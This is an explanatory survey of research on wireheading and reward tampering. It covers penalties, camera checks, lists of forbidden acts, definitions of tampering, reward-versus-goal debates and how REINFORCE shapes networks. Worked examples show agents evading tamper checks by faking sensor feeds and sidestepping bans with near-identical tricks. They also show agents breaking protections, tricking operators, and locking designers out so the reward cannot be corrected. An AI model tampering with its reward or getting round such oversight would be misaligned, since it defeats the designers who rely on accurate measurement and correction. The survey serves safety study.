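Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to avoid this problem and raise concerns about each. An agent could care only about its next few rewards, imitate people, avoid risks, or infer its goal from what people do. Another option is *quantilization*, in which the agent chooses at random among the good options instead of taking the best. In the version Everitt and colleagues analyzed in 2017, the agent explores, lists all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and picks one at random.

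This works because an agent looking for the highest reward will often choose a state with a false reward, while a random choice will probably miss such states if they are rare. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that maximize. The calculation assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in whichever one it picks. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for worlds where the agent can't stay in one state, but they describe that version as unsuitable for practical use.

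## What happens if "do not wirehead" is made the goal?

A designer could also forbid wireheading outright, but whether this works depends on how the prohibition is built in. If the penalty is part of the reward, an agent that tampers with the reward can remove the penalty too. A penalty can be unnecessary if the agent's goal is about the chessboard. An agent that checks for tampering through its senses can fake the check, and one given a list of forbidden acts can look for an act that isn't on the list.

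An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent has ten steps left. Honest work earns it a reward of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. Tampering from the first step earns it 1 per step, or 10 in total. The designer hopes a penalty of *c* will prevent the tampering.

### A penalty in the reward

Suppose the designer adds a line to the scoring program that subtracts *c* if anyone edits the program. The agent then replaces the whole program with "return 1", which also deletes the penalty. Tampering scores 10 and not tampering scores 6, so the agent tampers, even if *c* is a million.

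A penalty for tampering doesn't deter an ordinary reward-driven agent, because each step is scored with the reward function in force at that step, and the edited function contains no penalty. In the rocks-and-diamonds model that Everitt and colleagues used in 2021, an action changes the state of the world and the reward function together, so the changed function scores the new state and the penalty is gone before it can apply. The designer could still penalize an earlier state, such as standing next to a value tile, but the agent also has to pass such places during legitimate tasks.

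In some systems the old program might run one last time and penalize the agent. Suppose the agent gets −*c* at the first step instead of that step's reward, and 1 at each of the other nine. It now compares 9 − *c* with 6, so the penalty works if *c* is more than 3. But the required penalty grows with the length of the job. With 100 steps left, *c* would have to exceed 39, and with 1,000 steps, 399.

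The penalty also has to be larger if tampering might go undetected. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the old program detects the edit, *c* has to exceed 39 even for the ten-step job. These figures all assume that tampering yields a reward of at most 1 per step. In Aslanides's maze the reward was about 10<sup>16</sup>, so a single penalty would have to be about nine times that.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, considers capping the reward, which would rule out enormous rewards. But a cap wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, and an agent that can replace the scoring program can also replace the cap.

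The same paper suggests a way to keep the penalty from disappearing. Some agents plan by predicting the states their actions will lead to, and designers could base the reward on those predicted states instead of the present one. The old reward function can't affect the agent after being replaced, but before then it can still give a bad score to the plan to replace it. The paper compares this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug after taking it, but doesn't want to become an addict.

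### A penalty in a present goal

Making "do not wirehead" the goal amounts to current-goal evaluation. The agent scores the whole plan with its current function, so a penalty for wireheading in that function still counts even if the plan includes replacing the function.

But if the goal is about real progress on the task, the agent doesn't need a penalty. Let each step of honest work count as 0.6, as before. After tampering, the agent's successor gets a perfect score whatever it does, so it does no work. Judged by the agent's current goal, that future is worth 0 and honest work is worth 6 in total. Adding the penalty changes the 0 to −*c*, and the agent still chooses honest work.

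In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues write that an easy way to prevent dangerous changes would be to let the utility function depend on what the agent does to itself and penalize every modification. Their Theorem 16 makes this unnecessary for a realistic agent. They also see an advantage in leaving the penalty out, because some modifications are useful and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those. Suppose that faster code would raise the agent's progress from 0.6 to 0.8 a step, and its total from 6 to 8. With a penalty of 3 for any self-modification, the faster code would be worth only 5, so the agent would keep the slow code.

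There are still two arguments for having some penalty. One starts from a worry in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014), a survey of proposed remedies for wireheading. Yampolskiy doubts that rational agents will reliably decline to wirehead, because no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. An agent whose predictions were 99% accurate would still get one decision in 100 wrong, so a machine that made trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as it started running.

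That seems too pessimistic. An agent need not reconsider its goal trillions of times a second, and a wrong prediction does harm only if it makes a bad change look better than no change. Still, a penalty would give some protection, because the agent would change itself only if it predicted a gain of more than *c*, so small errors in its predictions wouldn't matter. But it would also pass up small improvements.

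The other argument concerns agents that are indifferent to changes in their goal, like the TI-ignoring agent, which will walk over a value tile that is in its way. Even a tiny penalty for changing the reward function would make it go around the tile. But the agent would also avoid the user, whose correction changes the reward function just as the tile does. To keep the agent off the tiles and still let the user correct it, the penalty would have to apply only to changes that count as tampering, and someone would have to define tampering.

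### Checking for tampering through the senses

Suppose the designer gives the agent a goal about its observations. The agent scores 1 for each step at which the camera over the chessboard shows a won position and a second camera shows that nobody has touched the first one. The agent can tape a picture over the second camera, then another over the first. It scores nothing during these two steps and 1 at each of the other eight. Since 8 is more than 6, it fakes both pictures. The penalty for tampering never applies, because the goal depends only on what the cameras show, and the second camera shows no tampering.

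The designer could add a third camera to watch the second, and so on. The agent would need another step to fake each added camera, and with four cameras it would gain nothing by faking them all instead of working honestly. A 100-step job would require 40 cameras, and no camera would watch the last one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes another kind of check, the trip wire, which is a weakness that designers plant and monitor. If the agent exploits it, the designers get a warning and can stop the agent. The paper treats trip wires mainly as a way to detect a problem, since a capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid it, and tamper somewhere else.

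Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. But that model is stored in the agent's memory, which the agent may be able to edit. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning agent that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. If the agent can inspect its own memory, it might find where this belief is stored and change it. An agent rewarded for believing it has never tampered could change that belief in the same way.

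Majha and colleagues aren't sure whether an agent that updated its beliefs by the rules of probability would still have a reason to edit them. The answer seems to depend on which beliefs are used to calculate the score. If the agent adds up how tidy it will believe the room to be at each later step, editing the belief raises the score. If it uses its present beliefs to predict how tidy the room will be, the edit doesn't raise the score, because those beliefs predict an untidy room and a false memory.

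### A list of forbidden acts

A designer might also forbid specific acts, such as editing the scoring program or covering the camera. The agent could then place a small second board showing a won position a few inches from the lens. In the numerical example, a list works only if it includes every available act worth more than 6. If editing the program is worth 10 and the best unlisted trick is worth 9.5, the agent can use that trick and get only 0.5 less, which leaves the designer no better off.

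*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on an AI alignment forum, describes this as a general problem with patching an AI's behavior. When people ban a plan the AI chose, very similar plans will often serve the same purpose, so its next choice is likely to be close to the banned one and may be just as dangerous. This applies whether the patch restricts what the AI may do or changes its reward. The problem goes away if the designer can check everything the AI could do, as with a program that can only submit legal chess moves, but nobody can check every way of fooling a camera.

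Making the agent averse to an act doesn't help much if the aversion is as narrow as the ban. In the talk on AI drives, Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own source code. If the system would gain from the change, it will look for a way around the revulsion. It might build another machine to run the improved computations, or add a layer of software on top of its source code and change only that layer.

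Physical and software barriers have a similar weakness. Omohundro (2008), the conference version of the drives paper, predicts an arms race in which a system that can't alter its own code tries to break the protection or trick a human operator into making the change. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about the rocks-and-diamonds research, also doesn't expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to keep working as agents become more capable. It recommends changing the agent's incentives instead.

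*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) puts more weight on security. It proposes training a reward function on human feedback, and says that tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, hardware and feedback, because a more accurate reward function wouldn't prevent it. The two recommendations are compatible. An agent with nothing to gain from tampering won't spend time looking for security flaws, and the security measures are useful if its designers got the incentives slightly wrong.

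### What counts as wireheading?

A designer could forbid wireheading in general instead of listing specific acts. The agent would then need a definition it could apply to acts nobody had thought of.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that wireheading is not a natural category. He imagines an AI whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button. The tester is supposed to press it when the AI behaves well, but the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, then the same software doing the same thing is achieving what its developers wanted.

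Armstrong tried to define the term anyway, in a later post called *Defining AI wireheading*. On this definition, an agent with some intended goal wireheads if it does three things:

- It manipulates a channel that is meant to measure progress toward the goal, and does so instead of making progress.
- The channel is narrow, meaning much smaller than the thing it measures.
- After the manipulation, the channel no longer measures the goal.

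The main example is an AI that has to raise the air pressure. It would be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, threatened the people who set the counter, rigged the world's barometers, or built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but not wireheading, because it does raise the pressure and is a change on the same scale as the goal.

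The word "narrow" makes the boundary vague. If the domes grow and merge, they eventually become one dome around the planet, which Armstrong wouldn't call wireheading, but there is no particular size at which they stop being wireheading. The boundary also depends on context. Armstrong leans against calling the circling boat in CoastRunners a wireheader, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. The same trick would look much more like wireheading in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect how well someone runs a whole city.

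A commenter on the post replied that the growing domes aren't a real problem, because no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized ones. That may be true of an AI without a prohibition. But forbidding a vague category gives an agent a reason to act at the category's boundary. If an AI gets reward for barometer readings and has a rule against small domes, the easiest plan is to build the smallest domes the rule allows.

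### Six places to tamper, and the problem of repairs

Majha and colleagues tried to avoid words like "narrow" by listing the parts of an agent that tampering can affect. They diagrammed an agent partly embedded in its world, so that its actions can reach some of its own components, and found six such parts.

| Target | How the chess agent could tamper with it |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Change a 0 to a 1 on its way from the scoring computer |
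| Reward function | Edit the scoring program |
| Observation signal | Replace each photograph with a stored picture of a win |
| Observation function | Alter the camera so that every board looks like a win |
| Belief | Edit its stored belief about the board |
| Belief update | Edit the routine that forms beliefs, so that any photograph counts as evidence of a win |

An agent's reasons to alter any of these depend on what determines its reward. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, only the first two matter. If it depends on observations, the next two also matter, and if it depends on beliefs, all six may matter.

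Majha and colleagues tested the first four by extending Aslanides's browser program, putting a different kind of self-modification tile in the maze for each test. The mazes were between 7 and 20 squares wide. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed it. The agents knew from the start what was on every square except the reward dispenser. The experiments therefore show that agents like these will take each route when they know about it, but not how an agent would discover one.

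Majha and colleagues define wireheading as acting on any of these components instead of on the rest of the world. They consider an agent vulnerable to wireheading if access to the components changes how it chooses to behave. Unlike Armstrong's definition, theirs doesn't mention what the designer wanted, which makes it easier to turn into a rule, but it doesn't work well for repairs.

Suppose dust on the lens makes the camera miss one in four of the chess agent's wins. The agent wins 80% of its games but gets credit for only 60%. Wiping the lens raises its score by a third without improving its play. By this definition the agent has wireheaded, because it has acted on its observation function. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may wrongly include some desirable corrections. They find it hard to see why an agent would correct a faulty reward function without a human involved,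 but easy to imagine one improving its own senses. Permitting such corrections gives the agent more room to improve itself but makes it less predictable.

| Act | Armstrong's definition | Majha and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tape a picture over the camera | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Wipe dust off the lens | Not wireheading | Wireheading |
| Build a small dome around each barometer | Wireheading | Depends on whether the air around a barometer counts as part of the sensor |
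| Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Not wireheading | Not wireheading |

Armstrong's definition correctly doesn't count cleaning the dusty lens as wireheading, because the camera measures the goal better afterwards. It works less well for an agent that repairs only the faults that lower its score. Suppose the camera sometimes misses wins and sometimes reports wins that didn't happen. If the agent fixes only the first fault, the camera becomes more accurate, but every remaining error is in the agent's favor.

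Everitt and colleagues count an act as tampering if it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the reward function to work. If one condition is that the agent stays out of the source code, even a correct bug fix is tampering. This rule is strict but easy to check, and the agent could still report the bug for a person to fix.

### Using the definition as a goal

An agent that followed Armstrong's definition would need to know the intended goal, since the definition refers to it. If the agent knew that goal completely, it could pursue the goal directly, and the prohibition would be redundant.

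Replacing "wireheading" with a more precise term leads to the same problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define reward hacking, a wider category that includes specification gaming. It occurs when an agent optimizes an imperfect substitute for the true reward function and gets poor results by the true function. The substitute is *unhackable* if increasing its expected total reward can never decrease the expected total from the true function.

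This definition is exact, but hardly any pair of reward functions satisfies it. If the agent may choose any way of behaving, including random ones, two reward functions that don't rank all behavior alike can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because an expected total is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two non-constant reward functions rank behavior differently, some change in behavior raises one total and lowers the other, and an agent can find that change. An agent told to avoid reward hacking would also need the true reward function to comply, and could then maximize that function instead.

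Avoiding wireheading may require less than this. A technician can tell that a thermostat is broken without knowing what temperature the owner likes. Similarly, an agent might learn what the camera is for, and what would stop it from working, before it knows everything its designer wants from a game of chess. Armstrong concludes that preventing such failures takes at least a partial specification of people's values. A partial specification could make "do not wirehead" a useful addition to some other goal, though "do not wirehead" doesn't give the agent anything to do by itself.

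### An agent with no other goal

If an agent's only goal is not to wirehead, it can achieve that by doing nothing. In the ten-step example, tampering would score −*c*, while honest work and doing nothing would both score 0.

Sitting still could meet this goal better than moving. Any movement of the robot arm carries a small risk of knocking the camera, so an agent that wanted to be as sure as possible of never tampering would not move the arm, and switching itself off would reduce the risk further.

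Something close to this happened to Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals to make interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy reprints Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

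(Eurisko also produced an early case of actual wireheading. It rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results, and one rule did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of those that had proposed them. Lenat's solution was to move the code that did the rating out of Eurisko's reach.)

Eurisko also aimed to make discoveries, so adding a real task doesn't automatically solve the problem. The agent has to value the task enough to accept the risks of doing it.

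The goal "make sure that nobody ever falsifies the reward" would cause more trouble, because it is about the world and an agent could pursue it very actively. The agent might lock the room with the scoring computer and keep out the technicians, because any of them might make a mistake. Ring and Orseau's agent guards its delusion box to protect a false reward. This agent would guard an accurate reward in much the same way, and neither agent would let its designers correct the scoring program.

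### Penalties and absolute bans

A designer who adds the prohibition to another goal has to decide how the two combine. With a *weighted penalty*, the agent subtracts *c* for tampering and compares totals, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. With a *hard constraint*, the agent removes every forbidden act from its options before comparing the rest, so even the 10<sup>16</sup> points in Aslanides's maze would not change its choice.

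Hard constraints work poorly under uncertainty. Suppose that reaching across the board carries a 1% risk of knocking the camera. With a penalty of 4, the expected loss is 0.04, so the agent will play on and perhaps move more carefully. If a constraint rules out every act that might disturb the camera, the agent can't play at all. The designer could allow acts with a risk below 1%, but 100 acts with a risk of 0.9% each have a 60% chance of disturbing the camera at least once.

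The two also differ in how they treat tampering by others. A constraint on the agent's own acts still lets it build a helper that edits the scoring program, unless the constraint also forbids building helpers. A penalty for tampering by anyone covers the helper, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep technicians away from the computer, and possibly to tamper once itself if that would prevent two later cases.

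The hard consistency constraint in value reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem of defining wireheading, but the agent can apply it only if it has good beliefs about which rewards an honest referee would give.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes another possibility, *variable indifference*, in which the agent tries to influence some parts of the world and has no interest in influencing others. A TI-ignoring agent has this attitude to its own reward function. Yampolskiy thinks that an agent could get around such indifference by acting indirectly or through other agents. That objection is stronger against bans and penalties, because the agent still has something to gain by getting around them, while an agent that is truly indifferent to its reward function has no reason to try. It could still have a reason to deceive its camera if the designer made it indifferent only to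 the scoring program, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that the variables a designer picks may not be the ones that matter.

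## Are reward and goals really two different things?

The remedies for wireheading all depend on a difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing reward, and some researchers doubt that there is one. In theory, a reward can be rewritten as a goal, and many goals as rewards. In a real machine, both are numbers that the machine computes and stores, and a capable machine might be able to change them.

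### Rewriting rewards as goals and goals as rewards

Rewriting a reward as a goal is trivial, because a reward-driven agent already has a utility function in Everitt and colleagues' broad sense of the term. That function equals the agent's latest reward.

The reverse claim is more ambitious. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. If so, a designer who wants an agent to win on the board could always express that goal as a reward to maximize. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

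*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) makes the different claim that maximizing reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels about the hiding place. The program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new opening sequences. The paper suggests that even giving an agent a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects could lead it to quarry stone, invent tools or build a company that collects pebbles. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that a single-number reward is sufficient.

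The pebble agent would also have an easier option, which is to trigger its pebble detector without a pebble. Silver and colleagues define reward as an observation that the agent receives from its environment, and they define the environment as everything outside the part that makes decisions, including the agent's own body and sensors. The detector is therefore as much a part of the environment as the beach is. An agent clever enough to quarry stone could probably also work out how to trigger the detector this way.

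### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to meet four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the theory of rational choice:

- It compares any two options, even if only to rate them as equal.
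- It contains no cycles.
- If A is better than B, a gamble with A as one of its prizes is better than the same gamble with B in A's place (independence).
- If B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

A ranking that meets all four has a utility function *u*, and a designer can turn it into rewards by paying out each change in utility as it happens:

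r = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

If utility is the number of games won, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each win. But a reward defined this way may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends only on the latest step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward of that simpler kind can't express every task. Suppose a robot passes two doors and should lock exactly one, no matter which. If it locked the first door, it must get more reward for leaving the second open than for locking it. If it left the first door open, it must get more reward for locking the second. A reward that depends only on what the robot does at the second door can't meet both conditions, but one that also depends on what it did at the first door can.

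Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition that rules out such cases. Take any two futures and put the same step in front of both. The difference in value between them may shrink by a factor γ, which depends only on that step, and their order may not reverse. Utility then takes the form

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

They proved that an ordinary reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

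Goals with a hard limit can fail, and "do not wirehead" might well be such a goal. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example, but the chess room can illustrate the same point. Suppose the agent should win as often as possible while keeping its chance of knocking the camera at 1% or less. If a cautious style wins half its games and never touches the camera, while a bold style wins 70% but knocks the camera 2% of the time, the agent should play cautiously.

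Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent plays at all. The cautious style wins 25% of the time with no risk, and the bold style wins 35% of the time with a 1% risk. Both are within the limit, so the agent should play boldly. This switch from cautious to bold play violates independence. No reward can produce it, because the coin toss halves the difference in expected reward between the two styles without changing which is higher.

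Rewards and utilities also differ when a history ends early. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at a certain point, which theorists sometimes interpret as a chance that the agent dies. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with an even chance at each step that everything stops before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and each later step's by half as much as the one before. The expected total is 1 for the safe course and 2/3 for the risky one, because the sum counts every missing step as 0. With a general utility function, someone has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth, and a high enough value would make the risky course better.

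These results concern which goals a designer can translate into rewards. They don't establish that an agent which maximizes those rewards will pursue the goal. Bowling and colleagues compute the reward from observations, either the agent's own or those of a designer who may see more than the agent does. If the observations are misleading, or if the agent alters the reward before receiving it, the agent can get a high reward without achieving the goal. Yampolskiy compares wireheading to counterfeiting. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and people can put a price on most things, but a counterfeiter gets the money without producing any goods.

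### The number inside the machine

Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* proposes replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function. A commenter on the post objects that this can't prevent wireheading, because the machine still has to compute the quantity, whatever its designers call it, and the result determines what the machine does. The commenter concludes that the machine's real goal is to raise the computed number, and that it will change the number directly once it is physically able to and has learned that this works.

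On this view, humans avoid wireheading only because their reward hardware is inside the skull and because people who have never tried it don't know what they are missing. The commenter would limit machines in similar ways, by making them either unable to reach their reward number or not intelligent enough to see the point of doing so, and would switch off any that found a way to reach it.

A related objection was raised against Dewey's agents, which score histories with their own utility function. Even if they ignore fake reward, they could still pursue fake utility. It is unclear how a designer would tell a machine to maximize temperature rather than a thermometer reading or its own perception of temperature. Another commenter on Heinisch's post points out that the machine has only sensory data for telling real utility from apparent utility. Like the problem with the bridge-building system,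 this is a difficulty about aiming the goal at the right thing, and it would remain even if nobody could alter the computed number.

Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for keeping agents from wireheading and found a weakness in each. They include the following:

| Safeguard | Weakness, according to Yampolskiy |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | Likely to work for early systems, but a superintelligent one might break the protection, use a third party or influence its designers |
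| Let the agent edit the function, but reset it soon afterwards | The agent can make one temporary edit after another |
| Impose rules from outside, as laws and religions do for people | Unlikely to work well for machines, though a network of machines might keep its members in line |
| Let agents compete, so that those that wirehead fall behind | A single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors |
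| Have the agent learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie the utility function to the real world | It isn't obvious how to do this |

Yampolskiy also reports a consensus that sufficiently advanced agents would not need these safeguards, because they would foresee the effects of wireheading and choose not to do it. The standard illustration is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yampolskiy replies that a real agent is more like someone who finds an unlabeled pill and has to work out what it does, and might get it wrong.

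Goals may have the same weakness as reward, because an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose was to fulfill goals in general, and then give itself easy ones. Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading was still unsolved for rational, self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

### Ranking worlds or ranking signals

The physical objection is right that the evaluation is somewhere in the machine and that a capable machine might alter it. But this doesn't give the machine a reason to alter it. Suppose that a goal-directed chess agent writes its evaluation of each plan to a certain place in its memory, and that it is comparing two plans:

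| Plan | Games it expects to win | Number it expects in memory afterwards | Present evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overwrite the memory | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The agent plays chess because its current utility function rates that plan higher. The function scores games rather than the contents of memory, so the million doesn't count. A reward-driven agent that received its reward from the same place in memory would compare 6 with 1,000,000 and overwrite that memory.

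This also weakens Yampolskiy's worry about fulfilling goals in general. An agent can understand why it has a goal without adopting the reason as a new goal. People who learn that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children don't usually start trying to have as many children as possible.

The physical objection is stronger for a machine that learns by trial and error. If the machine repeats whatever it was doing when its reward number rose, then overwriting the number once by accident will make it more likely to do so again, even if it never compares plans. Whether training a neural network with reward makes reward its goal is a separate question. Researchers such as Alex Turner reject the usual assumption that it does.

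Heinisch pictures AIXI as watching a screen of bars and using any means to make the bars as high as possible. An agent with a utility function would use the screen only to learn about the world, and would try to bring about valuable patterns in the world itself. Heinisch considers this strictly safer but also strictly harder, because someone has to describe the valuable patterns in advance.

A utility function alone doesn't ensure this, as Heinisch shows with agents that receive no reward and whose utility function can change. Each is offered the Simpleton Gambit, a bargain devised by Orseau and Ring in which the agent gets maximum utility from then on but becomes a machine that repeats the same action forever. An agent accepts if it judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end. An agent that scores each step by the function it will have at that step, like the hedonistic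 chess player, accepts if enough steps remain and the immediate loss is small.

Tomasik (2014), in an essay on how animals and AIs might fake their rewards, also distinguishes between judging an action by how the agent evaluates it beforehand and by how it will evaluate it afterwards. Tomasik expects many agents not to wirehead, because simple ones don't know how and sophisticated ones realize that it would defeat their present goals. An agent could still wirehead by accident, as when a light-seeking robot ends up pressed against a lightbulb. Tomasik calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AIs may prove it wrong.

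Tomasik expects a goal-directed agent to take more care not to wirehead once it becomes intelligent enough to understand what wireheading would do, whereas Heinisch's commenter expects it to wirehead as soon as it understands enough.

### What people would choose

Both sides appeal to how people behave. Tomasik uses a version of Nozick's experience machine that would make its users believe that they, their families and the world were perfectly happy. Someone who cares about their children would refuse, because they can foresee that the machine would leave the children without a parent. If somebody connected them anyway, they would be content and never know what they had lost. This is the same comparison as the chess agent's, applied to a family instead of chess games.

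Heinisch's commenter believes that anyone who pressed a button wired to their brain's reward center a few times would be unable to stop. Yampolskiy explains drug use by arguing that people have no explicit reward function, and that those without a strong goal have little to lose by wireheading. A person with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi, would be more or less immune. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

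The experience machine is weak evidence for either side. People give up nothing by refusing an imaginary machine, and they might refuse because they doubt it would work or prefer the life they know. They also choose before feeling its effect, and addiction suggests that feeling it can change the choice.

Turning down a real drug doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who cared only about pleasure might turn it down to avoid the misery that follows. Separating the two explanations would require offering people a machine with no drawbacks for the user, and no such machine exists. Even a clear answer would apply only to people, since designers could build an AI either way.

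### Reward as evidence of value

According to *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), reward and goals may look like one thing because reward has two roles in standard reinforcement learning. It is the signal that teaches the agent what to expect, and it is also what the agent tries to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people, different things fill these two roles.

If reward in people were just an innate signal set off by things like food, sex and injury, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button to trigger it. But people regard similar behavior, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a problem, and can resist it when they reflect. If reward were instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, it would be hard to explain how anyone acquired those goals, because learning them would already require something to aim at.

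De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and maximize. The signal from the retina is likewise evidence of how far away an object is, but the mind's estimate is about the distance, not about the signal. A manufactured reward would be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. (Basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness, and whose behavior we could explain even if nothing in the world were holy.)

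This is value learning applied to people, and a standard learning rule shows what it requires. In *temporal-difference learning*, an agent keeps an estimate V of how good each situation is and corrects it by the difference between what it expected and what it found:

δ = [r + V(next situation)] − V(present situation)

Suppose a mouse whose estimates are all 0 hears a sound and then gets cheese, which gives a reward of 1. Then δ is 1, and the mouse learns that the sound predicts something good. It would learn exactly the same thing if the sound came before an electric current to the brain that also gave a reward of 1, because the rule contains no information about where *r* came from.

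To discount a false reward, an agent therefore needs some other way to correct its estimates. De Font-Reaulx's example is someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Without such corrections, the rule still finds the true values in simple settings if the signals are right on average, but it fails if they are systematically misleading, as sweetness is for someone whose real aim is to eat healthily.

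De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about its own target. That seems right for tampering the agent recognizes, but this reasoning wouldn't help the household robot in the shower.

### Where the views predict different behavior

Part of this dispute is about words. A reward-driven agent behaves the same way whether one describes it as having the goal of getting reward or as having no goal of its own. It is also a matter of definition whether a number that depends on the agent's whole history still counts as a reward.

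Other parts of the dispute concern behavior that somebody could observe. In the following situations, a chess agent's behavior would depend on whether it ranks predicted rewards, has a fixed goal of winning on the board, or treats rewards as evidence of what its designer wants:

| Situation | Ranks predicted rewards | Has a fixed goal of winning | Treats rewards as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can have a real win that goes unreported or a false report of a win | Chooses the false report | Chooses the real win | Chooses the real win, if it is confident that the designer wants wins |
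| It gets a false reward and knows it is false | Tries to get more | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| It gets a false reward and thinks it is genuine | Tries to get more | Ignores it | May learn the wrong goal |
| The designer starts to reward draws instead of wins | Plays for draws | Plays to win | Plays for draws |

If people write the agent's decision rule themselves, they can tell from the rule which column applies. For a neural network trained with reward, they have to find out by testing it in situations like these.

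## Do systems trained with reward come to want reward?

Many people expect systems trained with reward to come to want it, because training favors systems that get a lot of reward, and aiming for it seems the most direct way to get it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this misunderstands what reward does. He argues that reward changes the network whose behavior earned it, and that the changed network may or may not care about reward.

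### How reward changes a network

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and often then train it further with reward. The simplest method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes how it applies to language models. The model receives a question *x* and writes a response *y*, one word or part of a word at a time. A short program finds the final answer in the response and compares it with the correct one, which gives the reward R(x, y). Training adjusts the network's internal settings θ to make the average reward as high as possible.

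REINFORCE works toward this by adjusting the settings after each response:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + α × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the network gave to the response it wrote, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the settings to make that response more likely. The number α controls the size of each step. A positive reward makes the response more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 leaves the settings unchanged.

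Suppose a chess agent's network has only one setting, θ, and chooses between a careful opening and a reckless one. It plays the careful opening with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), which is 50% when θ is 0. Let α be 1, and let the reward be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Game | Reward | Change in θ | Chance of a careful opening next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful opening, win | 1 | +0.50 | 62% |
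| Careful opening, win | 1 | +0.38 | 71% |
| Reckless opening, loss | 0 | 0 | 71% |

(In practice, trainers usually subtract an average reward first, so that a loss counts against the opening that led to it.)

The network never receives the reward as an input and does not need to represent it. The training program multiplies the update to θ by the reward, applies it, and moves on to the next game. If training stopped here, the agent would keep choosing the careful opening 71% of the time, whatever reward it received.

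The formula also shows that a large reward has no effect on training if the agent never receives it. Suppose the agent could tape a picture over its camera for a reward of 100, but would try this only once in a million games. In 10,000 games, there is about a 1% chance that it tries it. Until then, the 100 doesn't enter any update, whereas AIXI would take that reward into account as soon as it predicted it. But if the agent did tape over the camera once, the multiplier would be 100 times as large as for a win, and the agent would probably do so again.

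### Turner's argument

Turner claims that systems trained with reward will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also claims that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because it strengthens whatever in the network led to the reward rather than expressing how good an outcome is.

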